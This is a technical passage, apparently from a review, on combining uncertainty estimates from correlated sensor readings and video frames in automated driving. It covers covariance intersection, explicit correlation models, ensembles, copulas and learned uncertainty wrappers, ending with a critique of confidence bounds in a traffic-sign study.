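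Forsling and colleagues also simulated a car and a truck that both track a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchange their estimates. With naive fusion, the car's estimate was good at first, but its calculated uncertainty became so small that new measurements hardly changed the estimate. When the van turned left, this estimate overshot the turn, whereas the one from covariance intersection followed the van. This was one scenario, though they regard the behaviour under naive fusion as typical of double counting.

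### Can a guaranteed bound be smaller?

In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that when nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no linear fusion rule can guarantee a smaller covariance than covariance intersection. Any method that reports a smaller one must therefore be overconfident for some correlations. They give the example of ellipsoidal intersection, a competing method that had looked good in simulations.

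*Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) extended the proof to estimates that each cover only part of the state being estimated, such as a position from one sensor and a speed from another.

The proof does not extend to three or more estimates. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues constructed three two-dimensional estimates for which covariance intersection gives an uncertainty circle of radius 0.69, although a circle of radius 0.58 covers the results of optimal fusion under every possible correlation. A better rule for three estimates may therefore exist.

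### Using what is known about the dependence

Engineers usually know something about the dependence. Two cameras may share an error from the car's reference position, for example, while the noise in their image sensors is independent. Split covariance intersection uses this by dividing each variance into a part that may be correlated, A, and a part known to be independent, B. It inflates only A. For n equally good estimates with equal weights of 1/n, each inflated variance is nA + B, and the stated variance of the average is

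(nA + B)/n = A + B/n.

Suppose each estimate has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 may be correlated between estimates and 0.2 is independent. Fusing two estimates gives 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, the true variance at ρ = 0.8. Fusing ten frames with a correlated part of 0.44 gives 0.496, which agrees with the formula for averaging correlated measurements. Plain covariance intersection would give 1 in both cases. The engineer doesn't need to know how the possibly correlated parts are related, only that the parts treated as independent really are. If those parts share some error after all, the calculated variance can be too small.

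*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to errors with a component that affects all estimates in a known way. If two cars predict a cyclist's path with the same motion model, for example, an unexpected swerve makes both predictions wrong together, and the extended method can account for this shared error. Cros and colleagues proved that it gives the smallest guaranteed bound for two estimates under these assumptions. *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and colleagues, 2017) presented inverse covariance intersection for estimates that share some information, with no record of which. Cros and colleagues report that its bounds are tighter than those of plain covariance intersection in this case.

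Sensor nodes can also keep a record of the dependence for as long as storage allows. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) describes a method in which each node stores the most recent disturbances that affected its estimate and sends them with the estimate. The receiving node calculates the correlation from these records and applies covariance intersection only to the part of the error caused by older disturbances. A longer record makes the bound tighter but increases the amount of data nodes must send.

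### The cautious rule for belief functions

In Dempster–Shafer theory, a belief function can leave some belief uncommitted. A frame might support "pedestrian" with strength 0.92 and leave the other 0.08 uncommitted, rather than assign it to "no pedestrian". When two such frames agree, Dempster's rule multiplies their uncommitted parts, which leaves 0.0064. Like naive fusion, the rule treats the frames as independent.

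Thierry Denœux's cautious rule takes the smaller of the two uncommitted parts, here 0.08. Counting the same piece of evidence twice therefore doesn't change the result. For more complicated belief functions, the rule first breaks each one into simple pieces of evidence, each supporting one set of classes, and then takes the minimum for each set.

Like any rule that takes a minimum, the cautious rule has the weakness that the most confident source determines the result. It also adds no caution when one frame supports "pedestrian" and the other supports "no pedestrian". The two frames have no piece of evidence in common, so the cautious rule gives exactly the same result as Dempster's rule. The uncommitted belief is not an error rate, so the rule provides no guarantee about how often the fused output is wrong.

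### Merging prediction sets

A model can also express uncertainty by predicting a set of classes, such as {30, 80}, that is guaranteed to contain the true class with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction, a common way to construct such sets, uses the model's errors on separate calibration data to determine how large the sets must be.

Suppose three frames each supply a set with α = 0.08. Their union contains the true class at least 92% of the time, but it may contain too many classes to be useful. Their intersection is small, but it is guaranteed to contain the true class only 76% of the time, since by the Fréchet bound the three failure probabilities may add up. Gasparin and Ramdas keep every class that more than half of the sets contain. This merged set misses the true class only if at least two of the three sets do, so by the same argument as for the majority vote, it contains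 the true class with probability at least 1 − 1.5α, or 88%. An engineer who needs 92% can construct the individual sets with α = 0.053.

The same method works for distances. If three sensors each give an interval of equal width that contains the true distance with 95% probability, an interval of the same width around the median reading contains it with at least 92.5% probability, however the sensors' errors are correlated.

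Gasparin and Ramdas describe two improvements to the majority vote, but both are less suited to frames from a moving car. The first replaces the threshold of one half with a random number between 0 and 1, which restores the full guarantee of 1 − α. They recommend randomisation for automated systems, but the same images could then lead to different outputs, which makes a car's behaviour harder to test. The second improvement takes a majority vote after each new set and keeps only the classes that pass every vote. This gives a smaller set with a guarantee of 1 − 2α if the order of the sets carries no information. Frames of an approaching sign violate this condition because the sign grows from one image to the next. Shuffling the frames restores the condition, but this can only be done after all of them have arrived.

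### What the guarantee costs

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap between covariance intersection and independent fusion as the precision lost by not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure the correlation. For two estimates of variance 1, the fused variance is 1 under covariance intersection and 0.5 under independent fusion.

For votes, the conservatism of such a rule can decide whether a function works at all. Suppose a car may act on a speed limit only if the stated error probability is at most 5%, and each frame has an uncertainty of 8%. The vote in the traffic-sign experiment had an error rate of 3.69%, which is low enough. But a rule that has to hold under any dependence can never give an error probability below 8%, because the ten frames might all be wrong on exactly the same approaches. The car would ignore every sign, however many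 frames agreed. If a driver or another system then has to step in each time, using the rule also moves the risk elsewhere.

Even a rough upper limit on the correlation helps. A majority of three is wrong only if at least one of the three pairs of frames is wrong together, so

P(majority wrong) ≤ 3 · (p² + ρp(1 − p)),

where ρ is the highest correlation of any pair. At p = 0.08, a limit of ρ = 0.1 guarantees an error probability of at most 4.1%, about half that of a single frame, without any further assumption about the joint distribution. The guarantee is better than a single frame's 8% as long as ρ is below about 0.28.

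Neighbouring frames in the 90/10 example have a correlation of 0.44, so the formula gives an upper bound of 12%, which is too high to be useful. Spacing the frames out can lower the bound. In the version of the example where degraded stretches last 20 frames on average, at ten frames a second, the correlation is 0.25 for frames one second apart and 0.14 for frames two seconds apart. For a vote of three frames taken at one-second intervals, adding the probabilities that both frames in each pair are wrong gives an upper bound of 6.6% on the vote's error rate.

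## Modelling the dependence explicitly

An upper limit on the correlation tightens a guaranteed bound on the uncertainty. A model of the dependence gives the joint uncertainty itself, which is usually lower than the worst case but is correct only if the model is correct. Engineers can model the dependence with a covariance, an extra quantity in a filter, a list of hidden conditions, or a set of trained networks.

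### Two estimates with a known covariance

The standard rule for two estimates with correlated errors is the Bar-Shalom/Campo formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be estimates of the same distance with variances P₁ and P₂, and let P₁₂ = ρ√(P₁P₂) be the covariance of their errors. The fused estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights add up to 1. Its variance is w₁²P₁ + w₂²P₂ + 2w₁w₂P₁₂, and the weights that minimise it are

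w₂ = (P₁ − P₁₂) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁₂), w₁ = 1 − w₂.

Inserting them gives the fused variance

P = (P₁P₂ − P₁₂²) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁₂).

For the earlier pair of sensors with variances of 1 and 4 and ρ = 0.44, the covariance is 0.88. The weaker sensor's weight falls from 0.2 under independence to 0.04, which gives a fused variance of 0.996.

Reinhardt and colleagues show that the weaker sensor contributes nothing when ρ equals the square root of the smaller variance divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here. Above that value, its weight is negative. At ρ = 0.8 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so readings of 40 metres from the better sensor and 43 metres from the weaker one give a fused distance of 39 metres, below both readings. At this correlation, the weaker sensor's error is on average 1.6 times the better sensor's, so when the weaker sensor gives the higher reading, both readings are probably too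 high.

Such extrapolation is risky if the covariance is wrong. With these weights the formula gives a variance of 0.8, but if the true correlation is 0.44, the actual variance is 1.44, higher than the better sensor's variance of 1. Knowing only a range for the correlation also helps little when a system fuses repeatedly. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated seven successive fusions, allowing every correlation between −0.8 and 0.8 at each step, and the range of possible estimates widened each time.

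### Covariance from shared motion

Two trackers can have correlated errors even if their sensors' errors are independent. Suppose two cars each track the same cyclist with a Kalman filter. The cyclist's unpredictable movement between measurements has a variance of 1 m², and each measurement has an independent error with a variance of 1 m². Once the filters have settled, each estimate has a variance of 0.618 m² after a measurement, and each update retains 0.382 of the prediction error.

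Radtke and colleagues give the recursion for the covariance. In this example it has two steps:

- The prediction adds 1 to the covariance, because the same swerve enters both errors.
- The measurements multiply each error by 0.382, and therefore the covariance by 0.382², or 0.146.

If the two errors start out uncorrelated, their covariance is 0.146 after one round and 0.167 after two, and it settles at 0.171, a correlation of 0.28. The fused variance is then 0.394, but naive fusion would calculate it as 0.309. With noisier sensors, the filters rely more on their predictions, and in this model the correlation rises towards 0.5.

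A central computer can run this recursion if it knows every filter's gains at every step. If there is no central computer, the nodes can exchange the records of past disturbances described earlier. Each record lists how much of each disturbance remains in the node's own error. For either car, the latest swerve remains at 0.382 of its original size, the one before at 0.146, and the one before that at 0.056. Multiplying the two cars' matching entries and adding the products gives 0.170, almost the full covariance. Three entries are enough here because old swerves fade quickly, but slower filters need longer lists.

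After a fusion, the node combines the two lists with the same weights it used for the estimates, so it can use the new list in its next fusion. Each node also keeps a separate list for its own measurement errors. If its estimate comes back through another car, those errors appear in both estimates, and the node can detect the overlap from the lists.

The lists contain only what the model includes. Radtke and colleagues assume linear motion with known variance, synchronised sensors and measurement errors that are independent between nodes. Fog violates the last assumption. If the two cars' measurement errors had a correlation of 0.44, the true fused variance would be 0.49, about 25% more than the method's estimate.

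### Slow errors as part of the state

For errors that persist in one sensor, the usual remedy is to estimate the slow error together with the distance. Let d be the distance to a stopped vehicle, after correction for the car's own movement. Frame k gives the reading

zₖ = d + bₖ + vₖ, with bₖ = φ · bₖ₋₁ + uₖ.

Here vₖ is a fast error that is independent between frames, and bₖ is a slow one. The slow error is first-order autoregressive, so each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus a new random part uₖ. If φ is 0.944 and b and v have variances of 0.44 and 0.56, the total error variance is 1, and the correlation between frames fades as in the earlier example with long degraded stretches.

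Suppose the filter starts with a distance of 40 metres and a variance of 4, and the first reading is 42 metres. The filter splits the 2-metre difference in proportion to the variances, which raises the distance to 41.6 metres and the estimated slow error to 0.176 metres. Their variances are now 0.800 and 0.401, and their covariance is −0.352. The covariance is negative because the reading measures only their sum, so a larger distance implies a smaller slow error.

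The second reading is also 42 metres. The filter first predicts the slow error:

- estimate: 0.944 · 0.176 = 0.166
- variance: 0.944² · 0.401 + 0.048 = 0.406
- covariance with the distance: 0.944 · (−0.352) = −0.332

The expected reading is 41.6 + 0.166 = 41.766 metres, so the surprise is 0.234 metres. Its variance is 0.800 + 0.406 − 2 · 0.332 + 0.56, or about 1.10. Its covariance with the distance is 0.800 − 0.332 = 0.468. The gain is the ratio of the two, 0.425, and the update is

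d = 41.6 + 0.425 · 0.234 ≈ 41.7 metres

variance = 0.800 − 0.468² / 1.10 ≈ 0.60.

A filter that treated the whole error as independent would state 0.44. After ten frames the gap is much larger, 0.38 against 0.098.

The method needs φ and the two variances, which an engineer can fit to the measured correlation at each time lag. It works poorly when the slow error hardly changes. If b were constant, the filter could not separate it from the distance, and the variance would never fall below 0.396, however many frames arrived. A second sensor without that error would make it possible to separate them, as would an error that changes in a known way as the car approaches. A sudden change in the error, such as from glare when the car leaves a tunnel, violates the model's assumption that the error drifts gradually.

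### Inferring the condition along with the class

The same idea works for classes. If errors are independent given a hidden condition, a filter can track the probability of every combination of class and condition. In the fog example, the probability of a misreading is 0.02 in clear weather and 0.32 in fog, and 20% of approaches are in fog. The two classes, "pedestrian" and "nothing", are equally likely at the start. The network reads "pedestrian", then "nothing", then "pedestrian". After each reading, the filter multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of that reading given the combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

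| | Start | After "pedestrian" | After "nothing" | After "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.132 | 0.260 |
| Fog, pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| Clear, nothing | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Fog, nothing | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.368 | 0.235 |
| Probability of fog | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Probability of no pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

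A filter that assumes independence at the average error rate would calculate an 8% probability of no pedestrian, but the correct figure is 24%. The first two readings cancel out as evidence about whether a pedestrian is present, but their disagreement is evidence of fog, so the third reading should be given less weight.

This filter needs the error rate in each condition and the frequency of each condition. If the weather can change during a series, the filter also needs the probability of a change between frames. A rain sensor can supply further evidence about the condition. The filter can fail when a condition is missing from the list, especially one that makes the network wrong in the same way every time, such as an unfamiliar sign variant, because it would treat ten identical misreadings as evidence of clear weather.

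### Readings from nearby viewpoints

Listing every relevant condition may be impossible. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) faced this problem in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, where a robot wheelchair searched an office building for doors and signs. The detector's readings are independent only if the object and its whole environment are known. The researchers considered a full model of the environment intractable, so they used the distance between viewpoints as a proxy for it.

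In their simpler version, each new reading is independent of the earlier ones with probability α, and otherwise repeats the nearest earlier reading and adds no information. They set α to the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint divided by 3 metres, with a maximum of 1. The updated probability is therefore a weighted average:

new probability = α · (updated as if independent) + (1 − α) · (old probability).

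Suppose that after one reading there is an 8% probability that a detected door is not there, and a second reading with the same 8% error rate agrees with the first. If the second reading is taken from the same spot, the probability stays at 8%. It falls to 5.6% if the second reading is taken 1 metre from that spot, and to 0.75% if it is taken 3 metres from it.

A more flexible version replaces the fixed 3 metres with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the detector's score at a new viewpoint from the scores at earlier ones and states a variance for the prediction. When that variance is small, the new reading would tell the robot little, and α is close to zero. (The paper's formula does this, although its explanation reverses the two extremes.)

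Velez and colleagues compared their method, which models the correlation between readings, with a planner that treated readings as independent. In 20 simulated runs with two signs and two decoys, 93% of the signs that their robot reported were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. For the planner that assumed independence, these figures were 54% and 43%. That planner was overconfident and took its readings too close together. In 50 simulated runs with four doors, the correlation model found more of the doors (76% against 66%), but a smaller share of its reports were correct (53% against 70%).

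These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the correlation model, because the two planners also searched for routes differently. The trials on the real wheelchair instead compared the full planner with a greedy strategy that chose its viewpoints from the same kind of map of informative places. In five trials with a sign, the greedy strategy made no mistakes, while the full planner was right in 70% of its reports and found 80% of the signs. The full planner's path was about a third as long as the greedy strategy's.

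For a car, the main difficulty is that the distance between viewpoints captures only some kinds of dependence. Moving a metre can remove a reflection, but not fog or a gap in the training data. If nine more readings agree, each taken a metre from the nearest earlier viewpoint, the simple formula reduces the 8% to about 0.3%, even if the network misreads this object from every viewpoint.

### Fusing two classifiers with correlated outputs

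Classifiers usually output a probability for each class, and these outputs can also be correlated between classifiers. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) models the joint distribution of two classifiers' outputs for each true class. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. A Dirichlet variable can be built by drawing a positive random number for each class and dividing each number by the total. To correlate the two classifiers, the paper adds a shared random number for each class to both classifiers' numbers before dividing. The correlation increases with the size of the shared part.

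The model learns its parameters from labelled examples that both classifiers have processed. For a new input, it calculates how probable the pair of outputs would be under each possible true class and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose both classifiers give three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Under independence, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling raises the first class to 0.82. Trick and Rothkopf set up an example to match this multiplication rule at zero correlation. The gain shrinks as the correlation grows, and at a correlation of 1 the fused probability stays at 0.6.

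They also tested the model on simulated data, using log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the true class, so lower is better. At high correlations, fusion that assumed independence scored worse than either classifier alone. The correlated model scored best at every level of correlation, but the test favoured it because the data were generated from that model with known parameters.

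The real data were bookmakers' odds on English and German football matches and DNA sequences. The bookmakers' probabilities had correlations of 0.955 to 0.996, and fusing two of them brought no improvement. On one DNA task, two classifiers trained on different data had correlations of 0.46 to 0.71, and the model's log-loss was 0.301, compared with 0.421 for an earlier method by Pirs and Strumbelj that also models correlation. Each test set had only 60 examples, and on another DNA task the two methods differed by less than the spread between repetitions.

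Trick and Rothkopf also applied their model to each classifier alone, which corrects its bias and overconfidence without any fusion. With two nearly identical classifiers, the fused result sometimes beat both originals, but it did not beat the corrected single classifiers. Tests of sensor fusion should include this comparison, because without it researchers can mistake better calibration for the benefit of a second sensor.

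For a car, the model has practical drawbacks. It allows only positive correlation, so it cannot represent a camera and radar with opposite weaknesses. The joint distribution has no closed formula, so every fusion requires repeated random sampling. The number of correlation parameters also grows quickly, reaching 4,600 for ten frames and ten classes. The model does not account for neighbouring frames being more alike than distant ones.

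### Copulas

A copula models how the sensors' errors depend on each other, separately from each sensor's own error distribution. It converts each error to its rank, the share of that sensor's errors that are smaller, and then specifies a joint distribution for the ranks. A single model can therefore include a camera with a skewed distance error and a radar with a narrow, symmetric one. Jouini and Clemen used copulas to model correlations between experts in *Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions* (1996), and Sundaresan, Varshney and Rao used them to fuse decisions in *Copula-Based Fusion of Correlated Decisions* (2011).

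The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution. To model error events, each frame is assigned a hidden standard normal variable and counts as wrong if that variable is below −1.405, which happens with probability 0.08. A correlation of 0.75 between the hidden variables produces the earlier ρ = 0.44 between the errors. The probability that all ten frames are wrong is about 0.008, which is close to the beta-binomial model's 0.0064 and ten times the figure from the 90/10 example.

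Copulas that give similar probabilities for common errors can give very different ones for rare errors. With a hidden correlation of 0.75 and errors in 8% of frames, the Gaussian copula gives a 49% probability that a second frame is wrong when the first is. If errors occur in only one frame in ten thousand, that probability falls to about 13%. With the same correlation, a copula built from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values coincide more often, levels off at about 44% however rare the errors become. If an engineer fits a copula to frequent errors and applies it to rare ones, the result therefore depends mostly on the choice of copula.

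### Predicting several frames jointly

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty about the right model. An ensemble can provide a joint uncertainty for a series, but only if the calculation keeps each member's predictions separate.

Suppose two members each estimate the probability that a sign reading is wrong. For an unusual sign, member A gives 0.02 in every frame and member B gives 0.5. The average is 0.26. Averaging at each frame and then multiplying gives, for two frames,

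0.26² = 0.068.

Multiplying within each member and then averaging gives

(0.02² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.125.

Over ten frames, averaging the members' estimates at each frame and then multiplying gives 0.0000014, while multiplying each member's estimates first and then averaging gives 0.00049, about 350 times as much. If B is right, it is right in all ten frames, and averaging at each frame ignores this. For two frames the results differ by 0.0576, which is the variance between the members' estimates. This is the covariance formula for a hidden condition, where the hidden condition is which member is correct rather than the weather. To preserve the dependence between frames, the system needs only one running product per member.

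*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) states the two calculations in general form. Its example is a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with probability 0.5 each. If people disagree about the drawing, one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's, but if the network only lacks training data, the first label determines the second. As with the two coin forecasters, only a joint prediction distinguishes the two cases.

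Running a large ensemble in a car takes a lot of computation, so Osband and colleagues add a small network, the epinet, to an existing one. The epinet receives a random number vector and the large network's internal features, and each vector yields a slightly different prediction, as another ensemble member would. The large network runs only once per image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this combination made better joint predictions of labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it was smaller than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images.

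Scoring joint predictions requires related inputs. Ten photographs drawn at random from a large collection are usually barely related, so scoring them jointly provides almost no information beyond their individual scores. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) solves this with dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten with copies of them. The copies of one input test whether a model recognises that their labels depend on each other, and the second input exposes models that treat all inputs as related. In a simple artificial problem with at least five input dimensions, dyadic batches of ten separated the best possible model from an uninformed one more clearly than batches of 10,000 random inputs did.

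In the Neural Testbed, methods scored similarly on single inputs but very differently on joint predictions. The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, from flower measurements to small photographs, and the ranking of the methods closely matched the one from artificial data. The networks were small, and the repeated inputs were exact copies with a fixed label. Frames recorded while approaching a sign are related but differ in size, blur and lighting, so a good dyadic score does not prove that a method will score well on a series of such frames.

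An ensemble's performance depends on how its members differ as well as how many there are. An ordinary ensemble starts its members from different random weights, but they may still agree where training data are scarce. Adding a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each member keeps their predictions different there. Osband and colleagues found that this greatly improved joint predictions when data were limited. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) also uses dyadic batches of ten to score ensembles. For measured quantities, *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2021) examines how accurately Bayesian regression models estimate the correlations between their predictions.

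An ensemble represents doubt about the model, but it can miss dependence between errors caused by a dirty lens. If both members estimate an error probability of 0.08 in every frame, the two orders of calculation give the same probability that all ten frames are wrong, about 10⁻¹¹, even if mud makes all ten readings wrong together. Dirt may make the members disagree because the images look unfamiliar, but this isn't guaranteed, especially if all members learned from the same clean images.

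The remedy is to average over conditions as well as members. For each member and condition, the system multiplies the error probabilities of all frames. It then averages the products, weighting each by the probability of that member and condition. Suppose that member A estimates an error probability per frame of 0.02 with a clean lens and 0.62 with a dirty one, member B estimates 0.5 and 0.8, and one approach in ten has a dirty lens. The probability that all ten frames are wrong is then about 0.006, about 13 times the figure from the ensemble alone, and nearly all of it comes from the dirty lens.

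## Learning the fused uncertainty from whole sequences

A dependence model can be badly overconfident if its list of conditions omits one that matters, such as a dirty lens. Engineers can do without the list by treating a whole series of frames as one case. They run the network and the vote on recorded approaches to known signs and count how often the vote is wrong. If the vote was wrong in 3% of the recorded situations in which nine of ten frames agreed, the uncertainty for such a situation is 3%, whatever made those frames fail together. Nobody has to estimate a correlation, because the counts already include its effect. However, this method needs enough recordings, and they have to resemble the approaches the car will make later.

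### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, on which this approach builds. The wrapper is a program around a finished model, which it treats as a black box. It estimates the uncertainty of each output from quality factors, which are conditions that affect the input, such as rain, darkness or the distance to the object.

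The core of the wrapper is a decision tree. An algorithm splits the training cases by quality factors, such as the amount of rain, at the thresholds that best separate right outputs from wrong ones. Each case ends up in one leaf. Engineers then run new calibration data through the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf.

The uncertainty of a leaf is an upper bound on its error probability rather than the observed share of errors. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. For example, if 10 of 1,000 independent calibration cases are errors, the observed share is 1% and the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.4%.

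A domain expert can read and check such a tree, but its estimates jump at the thresholds, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a much higher uncertainty than one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated pedestrian detection. The best, a random forest (an average over many trees), had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree, 0.119 against 0.122, but its overconfidence was 0.059, compared with less than one millionth for the tree.

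Part of that difference may be an artefact. If a smooth method gives nearly every case its own value, each group of equal values contains a single right or wrong output, and the formula assigns almost the whole Brier score to unreliability. Two of the smooth methods had this result.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also learns readable conditions under which perception is unreliable, but it uses fuzzy rules, which a case can partly satisfy. The monitor keeps running in the car because rules learned from data misjudge some conditions.

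### Adding a memory

An ordinary wrapper considers only the current frame. Groß and colleagues added a memory, and their "timeseries-aware" wrapper works as follows at each frame:

1. The network reads the sign, and an ordinary wrapper estimates the uncertainty of that reading.
2. A buffer stores the reading and its uncertainty. It empties when tracking software detects a new sign.
3. A majority vote over the stored readings gives the fused class.
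4. The wrapper calculates four features from the buffer.
5. A second decision tree takes these features and the current quality factors, and its leaf gives the uncertainty of the fused class.

The four features are the share of readings that match the fused class (the ratio), the number of frames so far (the length), the number of different classes among the readings (the size), and the cumulative certainty. The cumulative certainty is the sum of 1 − u over all readings that match the fused class, where u is the reading's uncertainty.

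Suppose the readings are 30, 30, 80, 30 and 30, with an uncertainty of 0.3 for the 80 and 0.02 for each of the others. The fused class is 30, the ratio is 0.8, the length is 5, the size is 2, and the cumulative certainty is 4 · 0.98 = 3.92. If the third reading had also been 30, still with an uncertainty of 0.3, the ratio and the size would both be 1, but the product of the uncertainties would be the same.

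### The traffic-sign study

Groß and colleagues tested the method on the 1,307 filmed approaches introduced at the beginning. They randomly split the approaches into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing before adding the weather and lens defects, so no recording appeared in more than one set. They added each defect to the training images at low, medium and high intensity. For calibration and testing, they made 28 copies of each approach, each with a different setting from a pool of 2.7 million realistic ones, and took a series of ten frames from each copy, starting at a random point. Each of these two sets therefore has 10,976 series and 109,760 frames. They limited the trees to eight levels, pruned them until every leaf held at least 200 calibration samples, and calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence.

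Voting lowered the error rate from 7.89% for single frames to 5.57%, both averaged over the ten frames. It could not help in the first two frames, because the latest reading decides a tie, but it was more accurate than the single reading from the third frame on. At the tenth frame, the vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases. Comparing that figure with 7.89% slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because single readings also improve as the car approaches and the sign grows in the image.

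The falling error rate does not explain why the vote did so much worse than it would have with independent errors. If errors were independent, with a rate of 0.12 in the first five frames and 0.04 in the last five, five or more of the ten readings would be wrong in about 0.045% of series, compared with 0.06% at a constant rate of 0.08. The measured share was 3.69%, about 80 times the 0.045% expected with the falling rate.

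The table compares the wrapper with the other rules. The variance is 0.0526 for every method that votes and 0.0726 for single frames.

| Method | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, no vote | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 | 0.0661 |
| Vote, latest frame's uncertainty | 0.0039 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 | 0.0498 |
| Vote, naive fusion (product) | 0.0092 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 | 0.0490 |
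| Vote, worst-case fusion (maximum) | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 | 0.0588 |
| Vote, opportune fusion (minimum) | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 | 0.0481 |
| Vote, timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0356 |

The wrapper had the best Brier score and no measurable overconfidence, so all of its remaining miscalibration was underconfidence. It gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. The single-frame wrapper's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

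The comparison is slightly unfair to the other rules, because they are fixed formulas and the wrapper learned from fused outputs. Naive fusion had the second-best resolution in the table, so the product separates easy cases from hard ones, even though its values are far too low. Correcting those values on calibration series could remove the unreliability and lower naive fusion's score to about 0.0434. The wrapper would still be clearly better, so more than half of its lead over naive fusion comes from the information in its features.

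A separate comparison gives the Brier score for different sets of features:

| Features added to those of the current frame | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0498 |
| Length | 0.0498 |
| Cumulative certainty | 0.0457 |
| Size | 0.0431 |
| Ratio | 0.0370 |
| Length and cumulative certainty | 0.0361 |
| Ratio and cumulative certainty | 0.0356 |
| All four | 0.0356 |

The ratio alone provides most of the improvement. The length doesn't help by itself but helps a lot when combined with cumulative certainty, probably because a sum of 3.92 means near-unanimity after four or five frames but serious disagreement after ten. With both features, the tree can approximate an average.

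### What the test leaves open

Most of the dependence in this test arises because Groß and colleagues kept seven of the nine kinds of defect constant throughout a series. On the road, a car may drive out of the glare halfway through an approach, and the same ratio of agreeing frames may then correspond to a different error rate. Groß and colleagues expect the results to carry over to natural images because the added defects are realistic and other studies report similar gains in accuracy. This is a fair argument for voting but weaker support for the numbers in the leaves, which depend on how long each defect lasts.

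The study covers one network, one camera and one task. It also assumes that the system knows where each series begins, since the ten frames always show the same sign. If real tracking software merged two neighbouring signs, readings of the first sign would remain in the buffer and affect the result for the second.

All the test data came from the intended area of use, so the study omits the part of the wrapper that estimates the probability of being outside it. *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, a later text from the same institute, Fraunhofer IESE, describes how to estimate this probability for traffic signs during operation.

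### 280 frames of one sign

The quality of a leaf's bound depends on how many independent cases it is based on. The usual formula for such bounds is the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses it for perception error rates because it is valid for every sample size, while the popular Wilson interval can be too narrow when samples are few. But the Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent trials, as *Inspection planning under execution uncertainty* (2023) states.

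Groß and colleagues do not name their formula or describe any step that groups the frames by series or by sign. They set the minimum leaf size at 200 samples. One recorded sign supplies 28 copies of ten frames, or 280 samples, so a single sign could fill a leaf. The bounds therefore appear to be calculated as if every frame were an independent case.

If a leaf contains n independent cases and no errors, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the error probability at which n correct outputs in a row would have a chance of only 0.001:

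(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.001, and therefore u = 1 − 0.001^(1/n).

The result for an error-free leaf with 200 frames depends on what counts as a case.

| Assumption about the 200 frames | Independent cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame errs independently | 200 | 3.4% |
| The ten frames of a series are always right or wrong together | 20 | 29% |
| All frames show one sign, and only the sign determines the errors | 1 | 99.9% |

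The correct figure is somewhere between these two, because the copies of a sign have different weather and so add some evidence. They can't add evidence about an unusual sign variant missing from the recordings. If there were no errors on any of the 392 calibration signs and each sign counted once, the bound would be 1.7%. No method can get below this at 99.9% confidence without assuming something about how the copies of one sign differ. The wrapper's lowest uncertainty was 0.72%, which is below this bound.

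That value may still be right. The wrapper was not overconfident on 392 test signs it had never processed, which is good evidence that it is calibrated on average. But the 99.9% confidence is probably too high for the amount of independent data.

The question also arises elsewhere in the group's work. Gerber and colleagues made sure that no simulated drive supplied images to both the calibration and the evaluation data. However, they report the size of the calibration set as 402,040 data points, not as a number of drives, and calculate bounds at 99.99% confidence.

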